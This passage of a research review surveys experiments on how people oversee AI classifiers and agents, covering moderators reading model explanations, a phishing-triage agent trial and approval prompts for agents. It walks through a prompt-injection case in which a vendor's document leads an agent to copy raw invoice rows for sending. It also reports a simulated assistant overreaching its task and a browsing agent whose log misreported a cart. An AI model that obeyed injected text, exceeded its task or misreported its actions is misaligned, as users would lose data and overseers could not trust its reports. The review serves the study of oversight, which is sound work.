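The researchers' explanations helped more, but the researchers knew the right answers when they wrote them, and every explanation was correct. Workers could have classified every post correctly as toxic or harmless by always following the explanations. They classified only 64% of the subtly toxic posts correctly, which suggests that they relied on the explanations much less than they should have.

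The workers' opinions didn't reflect the difference in quality. About 77% of those who read GPT-3.5's explanations said they became more aware of subtle stereotypes as a result, as did 78% of those who read the researchers' explanations. An operator that surveyed its moderators could easily conclude that the two sets of explanations were equally useful.

GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4 already got 80% of the subtly toxic posts right. Better models should mislead reviewers less often, but reviewers may be no better at noticing the remaining mistakes, especially if they are used to correct explanations.

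All three kinds of explanation raised the crowdworkers' median time per post from about 11 seconds to about 15. Even the name of the targeted group, only a word or two long, added about four seconds, so Zhang and colleagues attribute the delay more to thinking than to reading. Snapchat's moderators may have worked faster with the tags because they already knew what to look for.

### Highlighted words

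Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, tested whether highlighting the words behind a classifier's verdict helps people spot its mistakes. After a panel rated Wikipedia comments, another 480 crowdworkers guessed what share of the panel had called each one toxic, choosing among four bands. The researchers picked many comments that the classifier had got wrong. Its predictions fell in the right band for only 37.5% of the sample, compared with 54.4% for people working unaided. An explanation that merely persuaded people to agree with the classifier would therefore have made them less accurate.

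| What people saw | Agreement with the classifier | Accuracy | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 43.2% | 54.4% | 10.2 |
| Comment and prediction | 53.5% | 52.5% | 11.9 |
| Comment, prediction and highlights | 53.3% | 52.4% | 10.0 |

Showing people the model's prediction made them agree with it more often, whether it was right or wrong. Adding highlights did not change agreement or accuracy, but it removed the extra time people had spent reconciling the prediction with their own view, so an operator who measured only speed would have counted the highlights as an improvement.

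Highlights also changed which mistakes people made. When people saw highlights without a prediction, they missed 35% of toxic comments, up from 28%, and wrongly called 13% of harmless ones toxic, down from 18%. Carton and colleagues suggest that people focused on the highlighted words and neglected the rest of the comment. The classifier highlighted little or nothing in comments it considered harmless, and people were less inclined to question this lack of evidence. In Meyer's terms, the highlights made people more careful about acting on a flag but more willing to rely on the absence of one.

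In *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023) compared highlights with counterfactuals, which are minimal edits to a text that would reverse the classifier's verdict. Their 283 participants reviewed 12 tweets that a classifier had flagged as anti-Asian hate. Six of the flags were wrong, so the task closely resembled reviewing false blocks. Participants were more accurate with highlights than with counterfactuals, but the researchers report no significant gain from highlights over the tweet alone.

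The highlights made the work less unpleasant. Discomfort rose by 1.7 points during the task with highlights and by 3.4 points without an explanation, on a scale from 6 to 30. Counterfactuals were harder on Asian participants, whose discomfort rose by 4.1 points, compared with 1.7 for the others. Counterfactuals also increased agreement with stereotyped statements, possibly because some edited tweets were still hateful. In one case, the classifier accepted an insult to Chinese people after a hashtag was deleted. In principle, a reviewer could learn from this that the classifier depends too heavily on the hashtag, but a participant could also take the new verdict to mean that the insult was acceptable.

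*HateBuffer* (2025) alters hateful text to protect moderators' well-being. Reviewers would need access to the original whenever the wording matters, so a system like this also needs a log of its changes.

### Choosing in advance where the filter may act alone

In the experiments so far, people judged every item. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) instead asked people to decide beforehand which of a classifier's verdicts to trust. Participants searched a collection of comments for a keyword and looked at the classifier's verdicts on the results. If the verdicts seemed reliable, participants added the keyword to a list. The system would then act on a comment only if it contained a listed word and the classifier called it toxic. For comparison, another group wrote simple rules that acted on every comment containing a given word, as Reddit moderators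 do with AutoModerator.

The researchers ran the experiment with 240 crowdworkers on two collections of comments. One contained Wikipedia comments like those used to train the classifier, and the other contained Reddit comments, on which the classifier performed much worse. The main measure was precision, the share of reported comments that were toxic.

Delegation gave higher precision than the classifier alone on both collections, and on Wikipedia it also beat the simple keyword rules. For example, the word "you" would be a very poor rule by itself, but it worked well with the classifier, which could usually distinguish insults from ordinary remarks.

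On Reddit, delegation did no better than keyword rules. One kind of explanation, a list of the words the classifier used most often in its verdicts, helped the participants who saw it write rules faster, but their combined rules were less precise than those of people who had no help from the classifier. The list included a common swear word that was a good sign of abuse on Wikipedia but a poor one on Reddit. More than half of the participants who saw the classifier's verdicts on Reddit comments chose that word, but it wasn't among the ten most popular choices of those who worked without the classifier.

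Lai and colleagues also describe trying a version of their classifier on a Reddit community, whose moderators asked them to shut it down because of its false flags. Delegation would let an operator limit a filter's authority instead of removing it. For example, the bank could let its filter mask digits automatically when a message contains the words "account number" and send the other cases to a reviewer.

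A delegation rule is also easier to audit than a shadow rule, since it states in writing which verdicts people have decided to trust. But someone has to handle the cases outside the rules. The experiment assumed that the system would ignore those cases, and its main measures didn't count the toxic comments missed among them.

### One recommendation or arguments on both sides

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users report illegal content, and users have to give reasons. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways a language model could help users do this. The 450 participants were ordinary internet users in Germany. Each saw 12 posts, two of which were illegal, and had to choose the legal provision that each illegal post broke.

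A third of the participants worked without AI. Another third saw one provision highlighted, with a short reason for choosing it. The rest could read arguments for and against several provisions, none of which was highlighted. In both AI groups, the advice was right for one illegal post and wrong for the other. In the group that saw arguments, wrong advice meant that the wrong provision had the strongest supporting case.

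| | One recommendation | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices when the advice was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct choices when the advice was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the advice was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The 28-point difference when the advice was wrong is large, but the 4.7-point difference when it was right could be due to chance. If both figures are accurate, arguments lead to more correct choices than a single recommendation once the advice is wrong more than about 14% of the time. Below that error rate, the single recommendation would be both faster and slightly better. An operator would need to know the filter's error rate before choosing between them, and might show the arguments only when the filter is unsure.

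Wrong advice did the most damage when it was nearly right, such as when the system recommended the provision on public incitement to crime for a post that incited hatred. Arguments helped most with these errors. People often rejected irrelevant provisions even when the system recommended them.

These comparisons are between two forms of advice, so they don't show that either is better than no advice. Many of the alternative provisions on the page with arguments had only weak or placeholder text, so some of the page's advantage may have come from not highlighting an answer rather than from the arguments.

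Participants also had to write reasons for their reports, and two trained raters scored what they wrote. The scores didn't differ reliably among the three groups. Choosing the right law didn't lead to milder penalties either. When the wrong advice was too broad, 92% of those who saw arguments chose a severe action such as removal, compared with 81% of those who saw one recommendation, but this difference could be due to chance.

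Feedback on a draft may be a better way to improve written reasons. *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025) reports an experiment modelled on Community Notes, in which users write notes to correct or add context to posts. Participants wrote a note, received AI feedback and could then revise it. The AI argued against the note, supported it or restated it, and 1,354 other people helped evaluate the notes before and after revision. The reported benefit came from engaging with counterarguments. In the reporting experiment, the AI offered arguments about the choice of law but did not comment on what the participant had written.

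### Explanations for the person whose post was removed

Platforms can also explain a removal to the person who wrote the post, and European law requires many of them to do so. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) analysed 32 million Reddit posts and found that explanations were associated with lower odds of later removals. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots. The study was observational, so communities that explain their removals may differ from others in ways that also affect behaviour.

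Even if explanations caused the decline, this wouldn't show that the removals were correct. Someone who loses a harmless post to a faulty keyword filter may learn to avoid the keyword, and this would look like a success in the data. A clear explanation could also persuade people not to appeal a wrong verdict, so the operator would have less evidence of the filter's mistakes.

### How many mistakes the experiments contain

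Speed and preference are easier to measure than the ability to catch a filter's mistakes, because every judgement can be timed but only judgements on wrong verdicts can show whether someone catches the error. Zhang and colleagues' result on misleading explanations is based on five wrong explanations among 30 posts, so one confusing joke could noticeably affect it. Nguyen and colleagues used six wrong flags, and Sekwenz and colleagues gave each participant in the AI groups one piece of wrong advice.

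Including more mistakes can also distort how people respond. Carton and colleagues' classifier chose the right band for 86% of an ordinary sample of Wikipedia comments, but for only 37.5% of those in the experiment. They acknowledge that such frequent errors probably made people more sceptical than usual. A moderator who sees one wrong flag after dozens of correct ones may be much less alert.

Schemmer and colleagues' reliance measures also need a first decision made without advice. Carton and colleagues considered asking for one before showing the classifier's prediction. This might have reduced the bias towards the classifier, but people would have had to judge carefully before getting any help, which would have removed much of the potential time saving.

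None of these experiments measured how often professional moderators catch mistakes in model-written explanations. Snapchat's professional moderators saw explanations that people had prepared, while crowdworkers and ordinary users saw the machine-generated ones.

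## Experiments with security analysts and people who approve AI agents' actions

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested machine-written explanations on 167 professional security analysts. The analysts sorted emails that Microsoft employees had reported as possible phishing, meaning messages that impersonate a trusted sender to steal passwords or money. Some analysts worked with Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent, an AI system that labels each reported email as malicious or harmless and writes a short rationale. Bono works at Microsoft, so the company was testing its own product.

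### Verdicts on phishing emails

Each analyst judged 25 emails using screenshots, the source text and a list of links. Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups. A control group of 52 saw the emails in random order and was told nothing about AI. A group of 56 saw the agent's verdict on each email, could open a file with its rationale, and began with the emails it had labelled malicious. The other 59 saw the emails in the same order as the second group, without knowing that an agent had chosen it.

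The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the collection, so Bono planted errors. Every queue held one harmless email labelled malicious and one malicious email labelled harmless. To make the "harmless" labels on malicious emails convincing, Bono reused rationales for similar emails that were harmless. For instance, a message that impersonated Microsoft 365 came with the rationale for a harmless email from Microsoft 365.

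Bono told the group with verdicts that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" labels and 95% of its "harmless" labels were correct. These rates matched the queue, where four of five "malicious" labels and 19 of 20 "harmless" ones were right. Pay depended on speed and accuracy, and analysts earned four points for spotting a malicious email and one for clearing a harmless one.

| Email | Agent's label | What the analyst did | With verdicts | Control group |
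|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | Caught it | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless | Malicious | Raised a false alarm | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless | Harmless | Cleared it | 86% | 65% |
| Malicious | Harmless | Missed it | 46% | 17% |

For emails the agent had labelled malicious, the differences between the groups could be due to chance. Bono concludes that analysts didn't rubber-stamp these verdicts, and notes that those with the agent spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group did. But each analyst saw only one planted false alarm, so the data also fit a 20-point increase in accepted false alarms.

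The "harmless" labels had a much clearer effect. Analysts who saw them cleared more harmless emails but also missed far more threats. In Meyer's terms, the agent made analysts rely more on the absence of a flag without measurably changing how they acted on a flag.

Some of this was a sensible response to what the analysts knew. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, a simulation without human participants, give a rule for when to escalate an alert:

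escalate if probability of a threat ≥ cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed threat)

Under the trial's point system, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. An email labelled harmless had a 5% chance of being malicious, so an analyst needed evidence from the email itself to justify overruling the agent. The emails contained such evidence, since 83% of the control group caught these threats unaided. Analysts may have looked less closely because of the verdict, or they may have accepted the borrowed rationale's explanation of the evidence. Bono doesn't report how many analysts opened the file containing the rationale, so it's unclear which happened.

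The new order of the emails also complicates the comparison. For analysts with verdicts, the planted threat appeared among the last 20 emails, after the ones labelled malicious, while for the control group it could appear anywhere. The group that got the new order without verdicts could have shown how much this mattered, but Bono doesn't report how many planted threats that group missed.

### What the verdicts gained and lost

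In each queue, the agent labelled 20 emails harmless, but one of them was malicious. Without the agent, analysts correctly clear 65% of the 19 harmless emails, or 12.35. With its verdicts they clear 86%, or 16.34, a gain of about 4.0. But their chance of catching the malicious email falls from 83% to 54%, a loss of 0.29 catches. The gain is about 14 times the loss, so showing the verdict does more harm than good if missing a threat is more than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm.

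An organisation could also leave these emails unread, which would raise no false alarms but miss every threat among them. The table gives the weighted total of mistakes for 20 such emails, counting each false alarm as 1.

| Cost of one missed threat | Read without the verdict | Read with the verdict | Leave unread | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.3 | 4.5 | 4.0 | Leave unread |
| 10 | 8.4 | 7.3 | 10.0 | Read with the verdict |
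| 20 | 10.1 | 11.9 | 20.0 | Read without the verdict |

The first row uses the ratio from the trial's pay scheme. Real phishing can cost a company much more than four wasted investigations. But the table leaves out the time analysts spend reading emails, and counting that time would favour leaving them unread.

The result also depends on how often the agent misses a threat, so an operator needs to know the agent's miss rate to use this calculation. If only one in 100 emails labelled harmless were malicious, showing the verdict would be worthwhile until a miss was about 72 times as bad as a false alarm.

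Schemmer and colleagues' two reliance measures, RAIR and RSR, can't be calculated directly from the trial because analysts gave one final answer per email and didn't record a judgement before seeing the verdict.

Comparison with the control group gives rough estimates of RAIR and RSR for the "harmless" labels, assuming that the groups were otherwise alike and that nobody rejected a label they would have agreed with unaided. Wrong answers on harmless emails fell from 35% to 14%, which implies that the agent corrected about 60% of the analysts who would have been wrong (RAIR). Catches of the planted threats fell from 83% to 54%, which implies that about 65% of the analysts who would have caught a threat unaided still did so despite the wrong label (RSR).

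### Leaving the cleared emails unread

Bono infers from these results that analysts should stop reading emails the agent has cleared. They tend to agree with the agent about those emails anyway, and reading them takes time away from likely threats.

The trial's headline figures are based on this policy. In a calculation that removed every cleared email from the queue and used an agent that made no mistakes, analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. Bono attributes 83% of that gain to the shorter queue and 17% to the verdicts and rationales. With a larger share of malicious emails and an agent that made mistakes at the rate planted in the trial, the factor fell to 3.1. Accuracy, measured by F1, rose 77% with an agent that made no mistakes. With the planted mistakes, it rose 48%, and the share of threats caught didn't change measurably.

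*Microsoft Ignite 2025* (Pinkston, 2025), a launch post for the product, lists "6.5X more malicious alerts", the 77% and the 53% as early results. It doesn't mention the missed threats, or that the first figure is a rate per minute of analysts' time.

The inference has a weakness even if the trial's numbers are accurate. Analysts who saw a false all-clear still caught 54% of the threats, and a company that left cleared emails unread would miss them. It would also stop finding out about the agent's misses, so it couldn't tell whether the miss rate had risen above 5% because attackers had changed their methods.

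A detailed audit trail doesn't solve this problem by itself. According to Microsoft's product documentation, the agent closes alerts it classifies as false alarms and leaves the others open for an analyst. It records an explanation and the steps behind every verdict, and analysts can correct a verdict and use the correction to teach the agent. But someone has to open a closed alert before they can correct it. The documentation lists performance measures such as daily activity, time per alert and computing costs, but no rate of missed threats.

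One remedy is to have analysts read a random sample of cleared emails without seeing the verdicts. At the rates in the trial, a sample of 200 would contain about ten threats, and analysts would catch about eight. They would also wrongly flag roughly 65 harmless emails, so a more experienced colleague would have to settle the disagreements.

An experiment with programmers suggests that seeing what one has missed can help. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete six short tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automated checks didn't catch. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but of the 71 defects with a recorded outcome, they fixed 28. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in their solution at four or five out of five.

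Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had performed. The share of hidden defects that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain some of this. A visible failure seemed to have a shorter effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed its checks, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, and the 11 cases came from six people.

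### Four ways to explain an alert

Bono's analysts all got the same kind of rationale, but *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) tested four styles on 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in security. Each participant classified 16 simulated alerts, four per style, as a real threat, a harmless anomaly or a false positive.

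The first style was a bar showing the AI's confidence. The second was a rationale of two or three sentences. The third was a counterfactual, for example that the alert would rank lower if its source address weren't on a list of known threats. The last combined a confidence bar with a rationale that the participant could open.

| | Confidence bar | Rationale | Counterfactual | Bar and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
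| Correct classifications | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Changed their first judgement | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |
| Trust score (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Workload score (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Average time per task | 18.4 s | 16.7 s | 21.2 s | 19.1 s |

Participants were most accurate with the combined style, though its lead over counterfactuals could be due to chance. The results don't show that any style beats having no explanation, because participants always saw one. Rajhans also doesn't report how often the AI's recommendations were right. If they were usually right, explanations that merely persuaded participants to follow the AI could produce the pattern in the table.

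The interface recorded when participants changed their first judgement after reading the explanation. Rajhans could have used these records to separate helpful changes from harmful ones, which Bono's design didn't allow, but reports only the total for each style. Rajhans calls the 23% rate for the combined style "justified" without showing how many of those changes were correct. The "trust calibration" score comes from a questionnaire, so a high score could equally reflect too much trust.

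The paper reports that novices sometimes accepted the written rationales uncritically. It also recommends logging which explanations an analyst opened before a decision, as evidence of due diligence. Such a log could identify analysts who never open the explanations, but it can't prove that the others read them.

### Rules that users write for an agent

Wrongly marking an email as safe leaves a threat in someone's inbox, but wrongly approving an AI agent's request takes effect immediately because the agent then sends the file or spends the money. People quickly tire of being asked about every action, so some systems let users write rules in advance.

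Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested user-written permission rules with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, an airport trip and the evening after it. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, including reading private messages, buying a $25 lounge pass and publicly announcing that the user was travelling.

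One group approved or denied every action. For another group, a language model had reviewed the actions in advance, and users decided only on those it escalated. The third group wrote a rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never".

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Users' own rules |
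|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Permission prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time on decisions and rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Approval rate when asked about overreach | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The people with their own rules blocked the least. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of people asked to approve each action, and this difference remained statistically significant when Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Their rate was also about 15 points lower than that of the group with model review, but this difference was not significant after the correction.

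Participants personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group. The other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. Even for private data, 23 of 35 people chose "ask". Choosing "never" would have blocked only overreaching actions, but they couldn't have known this when they wrote the rule.

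Yan's data don't show why people with their own rules approved so much when asked. One possible explanation is selection. People who chose "never" for a category got no prompts about it, so those who did get prompts may have been more permissive. But selection can't explain the whole gap, because 60% of this group's overreaching actions ran, even counting those covered by "never" rules, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already taken care of safety. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control.

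In the group with model review, the model escalated all seven overreaching actions and only three necessary ones. Users still approved 46% of the overreaching actions it sent them. The prompts described each action neutrally, so users had to notice for themselves when one went beyond the task.

Approving an overreaching action isn't always a mistake. Users may decide that they want travel insurance after all, and between 84% and 100% of each group let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. Excluding the airport call, the approval rates are 32% for users asked to approve every action, 40% with model review and 61% with users' own rules, so this one action doesn't explain the difference. In a log of the experiment, all these approvals would look like valid consent, and an auditor couldn't tell whether a user had deliberately extended the task or clicked carelessly.

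Yan recruited extra participants only for the group with rules, which weakens the random assignment. In the original randomised sample, that group had just 16 people and blocked 25 points less than the group that approved everything. The simulation also had no real consequences, and people might be more careful with their own bank accounts.

Changing what the agent plans to do may work better than relying on people to stop it. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising agents that operate websites, with 48 participants. Problematic actions were less common under strategies built around a plan, but people's success at stopping such actions once they were visible didn't improve as much.

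### Showing what an action would complete

Some requests look harmless because the approval prompt shows only the last step. Suppose a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A malicious note in a vendor's document leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, so the user can recognise the problem only by knowing where the file's contents came from.

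Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, designed a prompt for such cases and tested it on people. The prompt quotes the user's original instruction, lists the exact action and states the combined effect, with a link to the logged events behind that statement. In this example, the effect is that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The user then judges whether the action breaks the instruction.

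Eighty unpaid volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests, with one of four kinds of prompt. The third kind is a full audit trail because it contains the instruction and every logged event in chronological order. The fourth contains the same facts, organised around the consequence.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
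|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Compared with the short description, the full log cut approvals of unsafe requests by 22.5 percentage points and approvals of legitimate requests by only 4.2 points. People therefore became better at telling the two apart, which is what we would expect if a record helps them check.

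The benefit of reorganising the log is less certain. After adjustment, the consequence prompt reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The study had only 20 people per prompt and no analysis plan registered in advance, so the result is promising but not established. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with each version.

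Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, a much higher share than in ordinary use. If only one in 1,000 requests were unsafe and people responded at the same rates, replacing the short description with the full log would prevent 0.225 unsafe actions per 1,000 requests and block about 42 more legitimate ones, or 185 for each unsafe action prevented. Review would also take about six hours longer. In practice, people would probably skim the log after a few dozen harmless requests. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said time and fatigue influence how closely they monitor agents. An operator could show the full log only for actions that are costly or hard to undo.

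A log also has to be accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use a web-browsing agent. One of them used it to order a pizza and side dishes. The agent's log listed three items as added to the cart and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. To avoid this problem, Hossain and colleagues' system records the agent's tool calls and ignores the agent's description of them.

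Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

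The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment saw only correct statements of consequences. In a separate test, the software that produces those statements detected 107 of 120 scripted violations. When the researchers used it to automatically block unsafe actions by two small language models, 13 unsafe actions ran in 240 attacks, down from 110, and the models completed 206 of 240 legitimate tasks, down from 214. When part of the event record was missing, the software detected 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86%.

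A user who sees no warning because the software missed a violation is in much the same position as Bono's analysts who received a false all-clear. Hossain and colleagues say that a follow-up experiment should show people deliberately wrong or incomplete statements and measure whether they notice. Linking each statement to the logged events lets users check it, but they may not follow the link when the statement already sounds plausible.

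## Experiments on showing evidence, sources and inconsistencies beside a verdict

A link to the evidence behind a verdict helps only if people open it and learn something. Several experiments have tested this outside guardrail review, with people who checked facts, answered trivia questions, solved mazes or planned healthier meals. These tasks are only analogous to a reviewer's work. Fact-checking is fairly close, because an AI labels a piece of text and a person decides whether to accept the label, but a guardrail reviewer often has to interpret a policy rather than look up a fact.

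### Evidence without the verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested which parts of an AI's work to show to people who check it. Specially trained raters established whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's chatbot Gemini was accurate. An AI fact-checker then searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, used the majority verdict, and treated the share of valid runs that agreed with the majority as the AI's confidence.

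This confidence score measures how reproducible the verdict was. The AI was right about 87.7% of all the sentences, but only 60.5% of the 280 on which at most 62% of runs agreed. A majority vote of crowdworkers was right about 71.3% of those 280, and sending only these sentences to crowdworkers raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Ten separate groups of about 72 crowdworkers each then judged the sentences with different kinds of help. The table gives the accuracy of individual workers on the 280 doubtful sentences.

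| What people saw | All sentences | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The last figure is implied by the other two in its row. Quotations alone helped people when the AI was right and didn't measurably hurt them when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and the verdict made people agree with the AI more in both cases, so worse results on wrong verdicts offset most of the improvement on right ones.

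If people responded at these rates elsewhere, the full display would be better than quotations alone when the AI was wrong less than about 26% of the time. On the doubtful sentences, it was wrong 39.5% of the time. The same reasoning applies to a guardrail that escalates only its doubtful cases. Its verdicts are least reliable on the cases reviewers see, so reviewers may do better with the evidence alone.

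Neither raw search results without selected quotations nor a "debate" display, in which the AI argued for both verdicts, made a measurable difference. In Sekwenz and colleagues' study, users resisted wrong advice better when they saw arguments for several answers, but Jain and colleagues' comparison with unassisted people suggests that such a display may only avoid harm. The debate display was also twice as long as any other, and people may have ignored it.

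The benefit of quotations disappeared as workers gained practice. In a later round with the same pool of workers, unassisted accuracy on the whole collection had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped measurably on the doubtful sentences, and a display that included the AI's verdict and confidence made people less accurate than working alone. Moderators and security analysts also have practice, so an operator shouldn't assume that evidence which helps new reviewers will keep helping as they gain experience.

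### Whether people open the sources

Jain and colleagues' experiment showed the quotations on the screen, while *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested links, which people have to click. The study gave 308 people eight factual questions each, along with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither.

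| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so people agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones when the answers were shown alone. The changes from the first row are therefore more informative than the agreement rates themselves. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, as persuasion would. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. The rise for right answers could on its own be due to chance, but the difference between the two changes was statistically significant.

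Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link. When people opened a source beside a wrong answer, they answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% when they ignored the links. Those who clicked were still usually wrong, and they may have been more careful to begin with.

Some participants judged answers by whether they had links, without reading the links. Twenty-nine said they had rejected answers that came without sources. They could do this because each person saw answers with and without links. If every entry in a guardrail's log had a link, reviewers could not judge verdicts this way.

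Kim and colleagues' sources were real and mostly accurate, and they contained information that could contradict Theta. The provenance in a guardrail's log may contain nothing that could contradict the verdict. The bank's log, for example, shows only which sources the filter read, so the reviewer still has to open the complaints register.

### Explanations that contradict themselves

Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues prepared for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. A reader could find the mistake by dividing the first figure by the second, which gives about half.

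People agreed with 83.3% of the wrong answers when the explanations were consistent, 69.7% when the explanations contradicted themselves, and about 73% when there was no explanation. The contradictions therefore seem to have cancelled the explanations' persuasive effect, but they lowered agreement only slightly below the level with no explanation. The researchers didn't assign contradictions at random, so something else about the three questions with contradictory explanations may have made people doubt the answers.

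Reviewers get a similar clue when a guardrail masks a message on one run and allows it on the next, because both verdicts can't be right. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which conflicts between separate answers also reduced reliance on an AI. But people in their own experiment agreed most with wrong answers that had consistent explanations. A fixed rule that makes the same mistake every time could also win more trust than it deserves. Jain and colleagues' method is safer in one respect, because software compares the runs and sends the doubtful items to a person, who doesn't have to spot the conflict alone.

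### Why explanations help in some experiments and not in others

Researchers have disagreed about whether explanations can reduce over-reliance on AI. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes one of the largest tests. Its 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that following it blindly wouldn't be the best strategy.

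On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89%, better than either alone. When the words that most influenced the AI were also highlighted, accuracy was 88%, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations, even those written by people, did not significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either.

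On beer reviews and logic questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, the explanation improved accuracy by five points when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on books were easy to spot, and that participants, who got feedback after every answer, learned to rely on the AI less.

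Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, reached a more hopeful conclusion from five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's proposed path, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

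A highlighted path reduced over-reliance in large mazes, which were hard to solve unaided, but not measurably in small or medium ones. When the AI described its path in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong answers about as often as when they saw no explanation. In a small follow-up, the line marking the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants who saw it accepted a wrong answer.

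Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking. A highlighted path saves a lot of work in a large maze, but reading highlighted words and then judging a review takes about as much work as judging it without them, so people may accept the answer unchecked.

The experiments differ in more than the effort that checking takes. Every wrong path contained a visible error that anyone who checked carefully would find, but a highlighted phrase in a beer review can be positive even if the review as a whole is negative. The two sets of results are compatible if explanations reduce over-reliance when they make mistakes both easy to look for and possible to see. Fok and Weld's theory of verification also predicts this, and both of them worked on Bansal and colleagues' study.

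The blue line suggests a more ambitious guardrail log. The bank's software could search the complaints register itself and display "matches a complaint opened on 2 December" beside the mask. The reviewer would then see the conflict without looking for it, but this would work only for the kinds of mistake the bank had anticipated.

### Several answers from the same model

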